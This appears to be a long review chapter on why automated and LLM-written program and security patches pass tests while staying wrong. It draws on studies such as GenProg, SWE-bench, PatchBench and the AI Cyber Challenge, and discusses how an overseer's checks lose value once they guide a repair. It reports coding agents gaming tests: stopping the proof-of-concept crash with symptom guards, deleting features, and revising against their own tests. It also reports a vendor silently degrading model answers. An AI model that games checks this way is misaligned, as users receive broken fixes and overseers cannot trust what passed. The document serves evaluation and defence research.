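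AI researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the day after the release that Anthropic had apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now fall back openly to an Opus model. Secrecy may have had an advantage, since a person who sees a refusal knows to reword the request. But a researcher flagged by mistake would have taken the weakened answer for the model's best effort, and might have built on it.

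In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a form of model substitution in ChatGPT to produce more careful answers. OpenAI (2025) describes a router that sends sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The router worked message by message, so two consecutive replies to a person in distress could come from different models. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that the product would tell users which model was active "when asked". The Decoder reported that users got no other notice.

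## Why a program repair that passes its tests can still be wrong

RAIL Guard rewrites a text until it reaches a target score. For more than a decade, researchers in automated program repair have worked with similar tools, which change a faulty program until it passes its tests. A test suite is a more definite standard than a grading program, because each test specifies an input and the expected output. Even so, researchers have counted many repairs that pass the tests but are wrong.

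### From a failing test to an accepted patch

Most of these tools generate candidate patches and run tests on each one, a method known as generate-and-validate. The user supplies the faulty program and a test suite. At least one test fails because of the fault, which identifies the behavior to fix, and the tests that already pass help catch patches that break what works. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) describes the steps for two such tools, SPR and Prophet.

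1. Locate the fault. The tool runs every test and records which statements each one executes. It gives priority to statements that run in many failing tests and few passing ones, and that run late in a failing test.
2. Propose candidates. The tool applies a fixed set of edits to those statements. It may add a condition to an existing `if`, make a statement run only under some condition, or insert an early `return`.
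3. Run the tests on each candidate.
4. Accept a candidate that passes them all, usually the first one found.

Language models mainly changed the second step, because they can write edits that nobody listed in advance. Coding agents often also write the failing test, because users who report bugs rarely supply one. In either case, the third and fourth steps rely only on the tests to represent what the program is supposed to do.

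### A median function that got worse

Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published an example in 2015 that fits on half a page. Students in a programming course had to write a function that returns the median of three integers. One student submitted this, here with the variables renamed:

```c
int median(int a, int b, int c) {
    if (a == b || a == c || (b < a && a < c) || (c < a && a < b)) return a;
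    if (b == c || (a < b && b < c) || (c < b && b < a)) return b;
    if (a < c && c < b) return c;
}
```

Three different numbers can come in six orders, and the function handles five of them. It misses the case where b is smallest and a is largest, so for the inputs 2, 0, 1 it reaches the end without returning a value.

GenProg, a repair tool that deletes statements and copies others from elsewhere in the same program, had six tests to work with. Only the test with 2, 0, 1 failed. GenProg removed one condition from the first line and inserted a new second line:

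```c
    if (a == b || a == c || (c < a && a < b)) return a;
    if (b < a) return c;
```

The patched function passes all six tests. It now returns c whenever b is smaller than a, which is right for 2, 0, 1, the only test where b is smaller than a. For 6, 2, 8 it returns 8, and for 8, 6, 2 it returns 2, but the median is 6 in both cases. The student's version handled both correctly. On a separate suite of seven tests, the student's version fails one and the repaired version fails two.

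With a different random seed, GenProg produced another patch that passes the same six tests by returning c whenever no earlier condition applies. This patch is correct for every input. Smith and colleagues object that it keeps the student's checks for equal inputs, but if two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median. The six tests could not distinguish the correct patch from the wrong one, so the random seed determined which one the user received.

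### Two studies from 2015

An earlier evaluation had credited GenProg with repairing 55 of 105 bugs in large programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the 414 patches behind that figure, and 304 gave wrong output on at least one of the tests they had supposedly passed. Of the 110 that passed, 5 were correct, and these repaired 2 of the 105 bugs.

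Faulty test scripts let the 304 bad patches pass. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0 and did not check the image. For PHP, the script that judged each patch was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter, so a bad patch could crash the script in a way that counted as a pass. An overseer runs the same risk if it tests a repair inside the environment it has just changed.

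Of the 110 patches that really passed, 104 amounted to deleting a piece of functionality. Typically, one test triggered a fault in a feature and no test used the feature normally, so removing it made the whole suite pass. Some patches removed an overflow check that fired at the wrong time, which reopened a hole that could let an attacker run code. Others left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. To illustrate this, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove or bypass code. It found correct patches for 3 of the 105 bugs, at least as many as GenProg or either of the two related tools they examined.

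Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, and all were wrong. After they added a test for each of those bugs, it produced none. They suggest that GenProg's edits could not express a correct patch, or that its search was too close to random to find one. An overseer that finds no repair can still reject or escalate the output, which is better than releasing a wrong repair.

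Smith and colleagues measured overfitting with held-out tests, which the repair tool never sees. They collected 998 faulty versions of six homework programs, each with two separate test suites. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment, and a program generated most of the other from a model solution. GenProg and a similar tool repaired the programs using the instructor's suite. Every patch by definition passed all the tests used to build it, but the median patch passed 75% of the other suite.

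When a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them. An overseer that repairs a good model's output faces the same risk, because most of what it edits already works. Patches built using the generated tests also did far worse on the instructor's tests than patches built using the instructor's tests did on the generated ones.

Trimming patches to their smallest form did not reduce overfitting, so the runtime-enforcement principle of changing as little as possible does not prevent it here. The students' own repairs also overfit, even though the grading system showed them only how many tests they had passed. The programs' model solutions were at most 24 lines long, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger software.

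### How rare correct patches are

To find out why repair tools so often settle on a wrong patch, Long and Rinard examined the patches that SPR and Prophet could produce for 69 bugs in eight large applications, under 16 settings that allowed more or fewer edits. For 45 of the bugs, the tools could not produce a correct patch under any setting. Where correct patches existed, there were never more than four, and wrong patches that passed every test were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common. The exception was PHP, which has about ten times as many tests as any other application in the set and had only tens of these wrong patches for each correct one.

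Allowing more edits often made the results worse. A larger search space contained correct patches for more bugs, but it also contained more wrong patches that passed the tests. A tool that stops at the first passing patch was therefore likely to find a wrong one before a correct one. Testing the additional candidates also used up the 12 hours allowed for each search.

The tools still did much better than such ratios suggest. Under the standard setting, correct patches existed for 19 bugs, and Prophet's first passing patch was correct for 15 of them. Prophet tries candidates in an order learned from human developers' past fixes, so much of its success came from information that the tests did not contain.

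Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention*, collected a particularly complete set of passing patches. They used PraPR, a tool that makes one-line changes to Java programs and is fast enough to try every edit it can make. On the bugs in Defects4J, PraPR produced 1,988 patches that passed all tests. Reviewers compared each patch with the developer's fix and judged 83 (about 4%) correct and 1,905 wrong.

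A base rate this low weakens every later check. Let π be the share of correct patches before a check, r the share of correct patches that the check accepts, and f the share of wrong patches that it accepts. The share of correct patches among those accepted is then

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an overseer adds a check that accepts 90% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones. If half the patches are correct, 90% of the accepted ones will be correct. On the PraPR set, the same check would accept about 75 correct patches and 190 of the 1,905 wrong ones, so only 28% of the accepted patches would be correct. For that share to reach 90%, the check could accept no more than about 8 wrong patches.

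The 4% figure is a share of patches, and one badly tested bug can contribute dozens of wrong patches, so PraPR would not necessarily fail on 96% of bugs. The base rate also depends heavily on the tool. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) assembled passing patches from ten traditional tools and from RepairLLaMA, a language model tuned for repair. *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair* (2024) gives figures for D4C, another tool built on a language model.

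| Tool | Correct patches among those that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PraPR | 83 of 1,988 | 4% |
| Ten traditional tools | 129 of 819 | 16% |
| RepairLLaMA | 63 of 170 | 37% |
| D4C | 180 of 210 | 86% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the tools attempted different bugs and produced different numbers of patches for each. They still support the view that overfitting has become less serious. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of 11 tools in which those built on language models overfit less than older ones. It adds that automatic substitutes for human review, such as comparing a patch with the developer's, have not consistently predicted correctness better than passing the tests does.

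The formula shows how this can happen without better tests. A model trained on a lot of human code mostly proposes sensible edits, so π is high before any test runs, and most patches that pass even a weak test suite are good. The improvement lasts only while the model keeps proposing good edits.

The best figures may also be unreliable. The Defects4J bugs and their fixes are public, and *Decided or Open?* notes that models often reproduce a developer's fix token for token. That may be because many fixes are short, or because the models saw them in training. Campos and colleagues point to a 2024 repair competition with previously unseen bugs, where the best tool in one Java category correctly fixed 5 of 50. Models have improved greatly since then.

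One of D4C's 30 wrong patches is a new version of the median problem. Because the language model had seen the failing test, which contained the tag "src", it could write a patch that worked for inputs with that tag. Hiding the test would prevent this but would also result in fewer repairs, since all 13 models that Campos and colleagues studied did significantly better when the prompt included the failing test.

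### Coding agents that write their own tests

SWE-bench Verified evaluates coding agents on 500 real problem reports from software projects. Each report comes with tests from the developers' own fix, but the agent cannot see these tests while it works. Many agents therefore write a test that reproduces the reported problem and revise the code until that test passes.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) measured test overfitting on 449 of these tasks, known as TDD-Bench Verified. Agentless wrote the patches and e-Otter++ wrote the tests, both using either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o. The researchers ran the withheld tests on the patches that had passed the generated tests. They then let Agentless revise its patches against the generated tests and measured again. Wu and colleagues report the figures for both stages.

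| Model and stage | Passed the generated tests | Of these, failed the withheld tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first patch | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, first patch | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Newer models have replaced both of these, and their rates may well be lower. The effect of revision is more useful to an overseer. Revision added 22 patches that passed the generated tests for each model. Of these, 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the withheld tests, so about three in five of the additional passes were false. An overseer that rejected Claude's failing first drafts instead of having them revised would have lost 8 good repairs and avoided 14 bad ones.

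The researchers also ran an extreme version in which the system could see the benchmark's own test for the reported problem. Some of the patches passed that test but broke something else in the program, so even a test that reproduces the bug perfectly doesn't replace tests of the rest of the program.

How often a wrong patch passes an agent's own test may also depend on how the agent organizes its work. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) counted tasks in which a patch passed the agent's own test but failed the real tests. The rate was 17–26% for SWE-agent, which chooses its own steps, and 4–5% for Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence. The study attributes the gap to Agentless's more structured validation. However, the rate is a share of all tasks with a patch, so a system whose patches rarely passed its own test would also have a low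 rate.

The withheld tests miss faults as well. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduced PatchDiff, which generates tests on which a patched program and the developer's fixed version behave differently. It runs each version 20 times so that random test failures are less likely to look like real differences. According to Wu and colleagues, the study covered 877 patches accepted by the benchmark, from three systems. Running all the developers' tests, rather than only those the benchmark selects, caught 68 wrong patches. PatchDiff found differences in 260 patches, 215 of which had passed all the developers' tests.

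A patch that differs from the developer's fix is not necessarily wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. The share of wrong patches in the sample is therefore between 29% and 95%, depending on how many of the uncertain ones are wrong. More testing would not narrow this range much, because usually nobody wrote down what the program should do where the two versions differ. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an estimate that wrong patches inflate success rates on the benchmark by 6.2 percentage points on average, but any such estimate depends on how the uncertain cases are counted.

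### Stricter checks and lost repairs

Stronger tests catch more wrong repairs, but they also reject some valid ones. SWE-ABS, a project to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified, generated additional tests using the developer's fix as a guide. Before using them, its researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which a new test depended on some peculiarity of that fix, so a different but valid repair would have failed. Wu and colleagues report that the researchers revised or removed those tests, and that the resulting suite still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Most of the rejected patches may well be wrong, but the count depends on the new tests being correct.

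Tests that an agent writes for itself can be even less selective. In an experiment with SWT-Bench, a benchmark for test generation, researchers used generated tests to filter generated patches. Only 47.8% of the patches that passed met the benchmark's standard, so an overseer using this filter would have released more bad repairs than good ones. The filter also rejected 80% of the patches that met the standard.

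A filter can be good at recognizing wrong patches and still leave users with fewer repaired bugs. PATCH-SIM, an older filter, assumes that a correct repair changes the behaviour of failing tests more than that of passing ones. In an early study, it rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and none of 29 correct ones, but it also rejected 16 of 194 fixes by human developers, some of which legitimately reorganized the code. Later researchers applied it to the output of ten repair tools and counted how often the top-ranked patch for a bug was correct. Filtering with PATCH-SIM lowered the count from 176 to 127, while their own method, PRISM, raised it to 185.

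A test harness can reject a patch for reasons unrelated to its code. *Decided or Open?* checked how archives had recorded exact copies of the developer's fix, which ought to pass. On bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had produced such copies, 33.5% of GPT-4's were recorded as failures, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. The code was the same in each case, so the difference must come from how the test harness handled the two models' output. An overseer with a fault like this would reject good work from one model far more often than from another, and its logs would make the first model look worse.

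Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on 118.

### Programs that try to detect overfitting

Researchers have also built detectors that predict whether a passing patch is correct. Some look for suspicious patterns in the code, others run more tests, and others learn from labelled examples. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.35% accuracy on 2,274 patches for a detector of the last kind.

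Williams and colleagues tested six earlier detectors under conditions closer to actual use, on patches from the ten traditional tools and RepairLLaMA. One detector crashed on more than half of the traditional tools' patches, and they dropped it from most comparisons. For the others, they counted how many patches a developer would have to read before reaching a correct one. Picking patches at random did better in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the detector.

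The detectors made opposite kinds of errors. On the traditional tools' patches, Invalidator, which runs additional tests, kept 92% of the correct patches but also 65% of the wrong ones. LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model, rejected 87% of the wrong patches but also more than half of the correct ones. Random choice was hard to beat partly because there were so few patches to sort. Williams and colleagues cite earlier work in which a developer typically needed to read only two patches to be confident of having seen a correct one, if any existed.

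ComPass was not among the six, and it may be better than they are. But its published precision and recall imply that its data had about as many correct patches as wrong ones, and that it accepts roughly 89% of correct patches and 12% of wrong ones. If those rates held for the ten traditional tools, where 16% of passing patches are correct, about 58% of the patches it accepted would be correct. On the PraPR set, the figure would be about a quarter.

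### Why a check loses its value once it has guided the repair

Most of these failures involve tests with gaps. Qi and colleagues point out that such tests can still serve human programmers well for years, because the programmers understand the program and want a correct fix. The gaps matter more when a tool searches for a change that passes the tests.

Suppose a repair tool cannot generate a correct patch for a bug, as with 45 of Long and Rinard's 69 bugs, and each wrong candidate independently has a 1% chance of passing the tests. If the tool tries one candidate, that candidate will almost certainly fail, and the tool will correctly report that it has no fix. If it tries 100, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 candidates, it is 99%. The tool then delivers a passing patch for a bug it cannot fix almost as reliably as for one it can, even though the tests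 are as strict as before. Someone who sees only the final patch therefore learns very little from the fact that it passed.

Revision makes this problem worse than blind search does. An error message shows the model which output would satisfy the test, so the next draft is more likely than a random one to pass for the wrong reason. This can happen even if the model never sees the test. Wu and colleagues count a hidden test as part of the search if its result influences which patch the system keeps. By their standard, a test gives independent evidence only if both its content and its results stay hidden until the choice is final.

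The same check can therefore be good evidence for rejecting an output but poor evidence for releasing its repair. When an overseer first tests an assistant's function, the assistant has written it without knowing the result, so a failure is evidence about the function's quality. If the overseer then edits the function until it passes that test, it passes mostly because the overseer kept editing until it did. RAIL Guard's grading program is used in both ways, as is a proof of concept that guides a security patch.

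As a remedy, an overseer could revise a repair against one set of tests and hold back a second set to run once, at the end. The second set must also come from a different source, since tests written by the model that wrote the patch may reflect the same misreading of the problem. Using a different model may not be enough, because two models can share training data and the same wrong interpretation. Wu and colleagues suggest explicit contracts, tests derived from the requirements, checks that existing behaviour has not changed, and review by the people who maintain the software. Tests derived from the faulty program's own behaviour need particular care, because a repair may have to preserve the fault to pass them.

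The overseer's designers also have to decide beforehand what happens if a repair fails the final check. If the overseer revises the repair and runs the check again, the check becomes part of the search for a passing repair and can no longer serve as the final check. The overseer can avoid this by rejecting the repair or escalating it.

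## How security patches written by language models fail

Evaluators often judge a security patch with the same test the AI agent used while writing it. The agent usually receives a program's source code, a proof of concept (PoC) that crashes the program, and a report from a sanitizer, a tool that halts a program at a bad memory access. The report lists the crash stack, the chain of functions that were running when the program halted. The agent can rerun the PoC while editing the code, and the evaluators then judge the patch by running the PoC again.

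*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, on the 300 tasks of an existing benchmark called SEC-bench. The agent's patches stopped the crash in 97.3% of tasks, but 81% of the patches changed a function on the crash stack, which is where the failure shows and may be far from the root cause. On the 92 tasks where human developers had made their fix somewhere else, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function on the crash stack.

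### A crash replaced by a wrong answer

One SEC-bench task, CVE-2022-1276, concerns mruby, an implementation of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and its virtual machine executes them. The two have to agree on how a function call passes its arguments:

- With 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own register, a storage slot in the virtual machine.
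- With 15 or more, the compiler packs them all into an array and puts the array in a single register.

The virtual machine counts the arguments to work out which arrangement to expect.

Ruby treats assigning a value to part of a string as a function call. Such a call can carry two extra arguments, a keyword argument and the value to assign, so a call with 13 ordinary arguments has 15 in total, which must be packed into an array. The compiler calculated the correct limit of 13, but a later check used 14, so the arguments stayed unpacked. Because there were 15 arguments, the virtual machine still treated the first one as the address of an array. If that argument was a number, the program read memory it should not have accessed.

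The developers corrected the check in the compiler. The agent left the compiler unchanged and, at the point of the crash in the virtual machine, added a check that the first argument is an array.

| Call with 13 ordinary arguments | Before any patch | With the agent's patch | With the developers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign to part of a string, first argument a number | Bad memory read | No bad read, but the arguments are still not packed | Works |
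| Assign to part of a string, first argument an array | Wrong result, no crash | Wrong result, no crash | Works |
| Assign to part of an array, first argument a number | Bad memory read | Bad memory read | Works |

In the second row, the virtual machine treats the contents of the user's array as the whole argument list and computes an answer from them. That fault already existed, but the agent removed the crash that could have led someone to it. The PoC now passes, but string assignments can still return wrong answers without an error.

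### How PatchBench checks a patch

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to catch patches like this one. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, all based on past vulnerabilities whose fix lay off the crash stack. They also compared two sets of functions: F₁, those on the call stack when the PoC first reaches the place that needs fixing, and F₂, those on the crash stack. The overlap is

ρ = |F₁ ∩ F₂| / |F₁ ∪ F₂|

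and PatchBench includes only tasks where ρ is at most ½. An agent therefore has to search beyond the functions named in the report.

Agents may also remember the historical fixes from training. On SEC-bench, between 22% and 28% of the patches from three agents closely resembled the developers' own. PatchBench moves each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and changes the code around it, for example by renaming variables and restructuring loops. There, the share of close matches fell to 1.4% or less. An older result also hints at memorization. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) found that 14 models of the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o era patched real vulnerabilities more effectively than artificial variants of them.

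Each patch goes through three stages of validation:

1. The original PoC must no longer cause a sanitizer error.
2. Related crashing inputs must not cause one either. A fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically, spends ten minutes on inputs that follow the PoC's path part of the way and then diverge. A second fuzzer explores more widely for another ten minutes. The first typically finds 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability and the second 4.
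3. On harmless inputs, the patched program must cause no new sanitizer errors and must give the same output as a reference version, which carries a fix that the researchers checked by hand. It must also pass every unit test that the reference version passes.

The agents had the original PoC and a command to run it, but not the fuzzers' inputs. On average, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, and the agents solved 45.3% of tasks. A task counted as solved if the patch passed all three stages. The last column of the table divides the third by the first.

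| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Stopped related crashes | Solved | Solved, as a share of crashes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% | 61% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% | 59% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 58% |
| Atlantis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% | 53% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% | 52% |
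| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% | 57% |
| Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% | 59% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 44% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 38.0% | 44% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% | 55% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% | 64% |

OpenHands is an open-source agent that works with many models. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck were the top three systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 patching competition.

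The last column shows how often an overseer would be right if it released every patch that stopped the original crash. RoboDuck solved the fewest tasks but did best on this measure. The overseer would release 63 good patches and 36 bad ones from RoboDuck, compared with 90 good and 115 bad from GPT-5 in OpenHands. RoboDuck often produced no patch, partly because of technical failures and partly because its design lets the model end a run when its confidence is too low.

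Raising the computing budget from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and there were 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved.

These rates apply to tasks chosen because the crash report points away from the fault, so an average vulnerability is probably easier to patch. But the agents received accurate crash reports, whereas 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* describes tests in which the guidance could be wrong.

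Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison to see whether it had rejected any sound ones, and all 18 were wrong. Dropping the comparison would have raised the agents' scores by 8.1 percentage points on average. Of the Codex patches that passed all three stages, 7.1% still left the root cause partly unfixed. Correcting for that lowers Codex's score from 59.2% to about 55%.

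An overseer in everyday use has no reference version to compare a patch with, because nobody has fixed the fault yet. If it compared the patch with the unpatched program instead, it could reject a fix like the mruby developers', which changes the program's output.

### Four ways to stop a crash without fixing the fault

Shen and colleagues sorted the patches that stopped the original crash but failed later checks into four patterns, which can overlap. In the most common pattern, the agent put an incomplete guard, such as a bounds check or an early return, near the crash. Codex did this in 41 of 81 such patches, Claude Code in 47 of 87, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash in 39 of 72. In the chemistry library RDKit, for instance, Codex enlarged an array just before the program wrote past its end. This stopped that overflow, but other inputs carried the same malformed values into different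 arrays.

A patch can also block every known crash and still change what the program computes, because the agent edited the wrong place. The library assimp loads 3D models, which consist of flat faces. One of its loops skipped invalid faces without advancing a counter, and the program later overflowed. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which removed the overflow but changed the layout of the loaded model and its number of faces. Of the 18 Codex patches that only the output comparison caught, 15 were of this kind.

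Some agents delete the code that crashes. This can be right, for example when a program frees the same memory twice and the agent removes the second attempt. In the network analysis library nDPI, however, Buttercup avoided an overflow by deleting the whole block that extracts metadata from encrypted connections, so its patch passed the proof-of-concept test by removing the feature.

The fourth pattern is a check that is too broad and rejects harmless inputs along with dangerous ones. Shen and colleagues found it less often, since agents' checks tend to be too narrow. It accounted for the other 3 of the 18 Codex patches.

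A bug in the programming language PHP's `range()` function shows how an over-broad check can pass ordinary tests. The function lists the values between two endpoints. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a crash caused by the call `range(9.9, [])`. Internally, PHP gives each data type a number, including 5 for a decimal number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. To decide whether to treat the endpoints as strings, the code added their type numbers and checked whether the total was at least 12. Two strings total 12, but a decimal number and an array do too, so this call passed the check.

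One possible patch checks the types just before the unsafe step and throws an error unless both endpoints are strings. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests. But PHP deliberately allows mixing numbers and numeric strings, as in `range(9.9, '0')`, and this patch rejects that call. PHP's maintainers instead replaced the addition with a direct check of the types. They also added a test for the exact result of `range(9.9, '0')`, and the first patch fails it.

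### What the maintainers' tests catch

Le and colleagues at Northwestern University based their study on tests like the one for `range(9.9, '0')`. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust, choosing only bugs whose official fix came with new or revised tests. The open-source agent OpenCode then tried to fix all 112 with three generations of Claude, without access to those tests.

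| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the existing tests | Passed the maintainers' new tests | Stopped the crash but failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 | 109 | 49 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 106 | 54 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | 106 | 68 | 33 |

Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, but a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the new tests, down from 44% with Sonnet 4.0. In Le and colleagues' figures, the number of patches that passed the new tests rose by 19 over the whole period from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, while the number that stopped the crash rose by 14. This contradicts their statement that performance on the new tests improves much more slowly than crash-stopping.

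Showing the agent the PoC mainly helped it stop the PoC from causing a crash. On the 62 Go bugs, where the PoC was a short readable program, Sonnet 4.0 stopped 43 crashes without seeing it and 59 with it, but the number of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. Similarly, when agents revised code against their own tests, most of the additional passes were false. On the 25 C and C++ bugs, where the PoC was a file of raw input, showing it to the agent changed neither number.

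A patch that fails a maintainers' test may still be defensible. Le and colleagues treat a pass as a sign that the patch matches the maintainers' intent, not as proof that it is correct. They ran each condition once, so differences of a few bugs may be due to chance.

Grading errors can also cause a correct patch to be recorded as a failure. In one case, Claude Code correctly fixed a fault in the Go web framework Fiber and updated a test to match. The evaluator could not insert the maintainers' version of the same test because the file had changed, so it recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before grading.

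### What human reviewers found

Some faults show up only when a person reads the patch. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, produced many patches to read. In its August 2025 final, seven teams' systems had to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. Most of the 63 vulnerabilities were new ones that the organizers had planted in C and Java projects, so the models could not have memorized their fixes.

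Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran two ordinary agents on the same vulnerabilities with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Code produced 53 patches that built, stopped the proof-of-concept exploit and passed the project's tests. Two experts checked each patch and found 20 wrong. A simpler agent, MultiRetrieval, produced 57 such patches, of which 26 were wrong.

The better competition systems had lower error rates, 16% for Team Atlanta's and 21% for Trail of Bits's. None of Shellphish's patches was wrong, but the team filtered them strictly, including with five minutes of fuzzing, and the vulnerabilities it patched may have been easier. The more accurate systems tested patches against several proofs of concept, fuzzed the patched program or had a model criticize the patch. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much each check contributed.

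Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the exercise with ten combinations of agents and newer models: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex, and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent had up to three attempts per vulnerability and received the error output after a failure. The best combinations correctly patched about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities, and around 20% of their passing patches were wrong. The weakest correctly patched about 36, and around 40% of the passing patches were wrong.

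The team reviewed all 630 patches by hand and found 145 that had passed every automatic check but were still wrong, some for more than one reason.

| Fault | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | A correct check for a missing value also returned early and skipped later steps |
| Treated the symptom | 38 | The agent enlarged a buffer without correcting the miscalculated size |
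| Guard too weak | 28 | A new limit on memory requests still allowed huge ones |
| Relied on the wrong function or type | 15 | The patch trusted a packet's stated length, which the attacker controls |
| Wrong security strategy | 15 | The patch restricted a dangerous lookup feature that should have been off altogether |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | The patch was reasonable but imperfect |

Changed behaviour is the largest group here, whereas incomplete guards were the largest in PatchBench. One likely reason is that every root cause in PatchBench is away from the crash, so a guard at the crash site is more likely to miss it. The packet-length error fits none of PatchBench's four patterns well. It occurred in Wireshark, a program that inspects network traffic, where one function returns the length stated in the packet. Many agents used this function to limit a memory operation, so the attacker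 could still choose the limit. To avoid this mistake, an agent must know which values the program can trust, which a crash report does not show.

Misleading reports caused other errors. The networking library Mongoose combines its source files into one, but the sanitizer reports listed the separate files, so agents patched those and missed the combined file. When a program hung in an endless loop, agents often capped the number of iterations without fixing the faulty loop condition.

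Team Atlanta had GPT-5.3 Codex choose among several agents' patches for the same vulnerability. The model was told only that all the patches had passed the automatic checks. Choosing from three candidates worked best on average and did at least as well as always using the best single agent. Comparing patches side by side apparently reveals faults that the tests miss, such as needlessly convoluted edits.

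Human review has limits as an oracle too. A second reviewer checked 456 of Team Atlanta's 630 patches, and each combination ran only once.

Newer models produce fewer patches that pass but are wrong. On the AI Cyber Challenge vulnerabilities, the share fell from 38% for Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to around 20% for the best combinations of early 2026. In PatchBench, it fell from 56% for GPT-5 to 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both running in OpenHands. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5 or later frontier models, for which the share may be lower still.

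### Patches from a model that cannot run code

The agents in these studies could explore the project and test their edits. The model in *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) could do neither. It was one of Google's Gemini Flash series (the paper names both 2.0 and 3.0), and it was given the vulnerable Java code and the type of weakness and had to return a corrected version in one reply. It produced 319 patches for 64 vulnerabilities from Vul4J, a benchmark that pairs each vulnerability with an exploit test.

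| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the exploit and passed the project's tests | 79 | 24.8% |
| Failed both | 164 | 51.4% |
| Did not compile | 42 | 13.2% |
| Passed the project's tests but remained exploitable | 33 | 10.3% |
| Blocked the exploit but failed the project's tests | 1 | 0.3% |

Al-Maamari considers the 33 patches that work but remain exploitable the most dangerous, because they would pass a company's usual automated tests. An overseer that also ran the exploit test would catch all of them.

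Of the 80 patches that blocked the exploit, 79 also passed the project's tests. But passing existing tests doesn't show that a patch is correct. In the Northwestern study, nearly all patches passed the existing tests, and the maintainers' new tests then exposed many bad ones. The 24.8% is therefore better read as the share of plausible patches, and the share of correct ones may be lower.

The 164 patches that failed both checks may look worse than they were. Half of all patches passed at least 99.9% of the tests that the human fix passes, so many of the 164 probably failed only one or two tests. Vul4J stores its exploit tests in the same format as ordinary tests. If the full test run included them, some patches may have failed both checks because of the same test.

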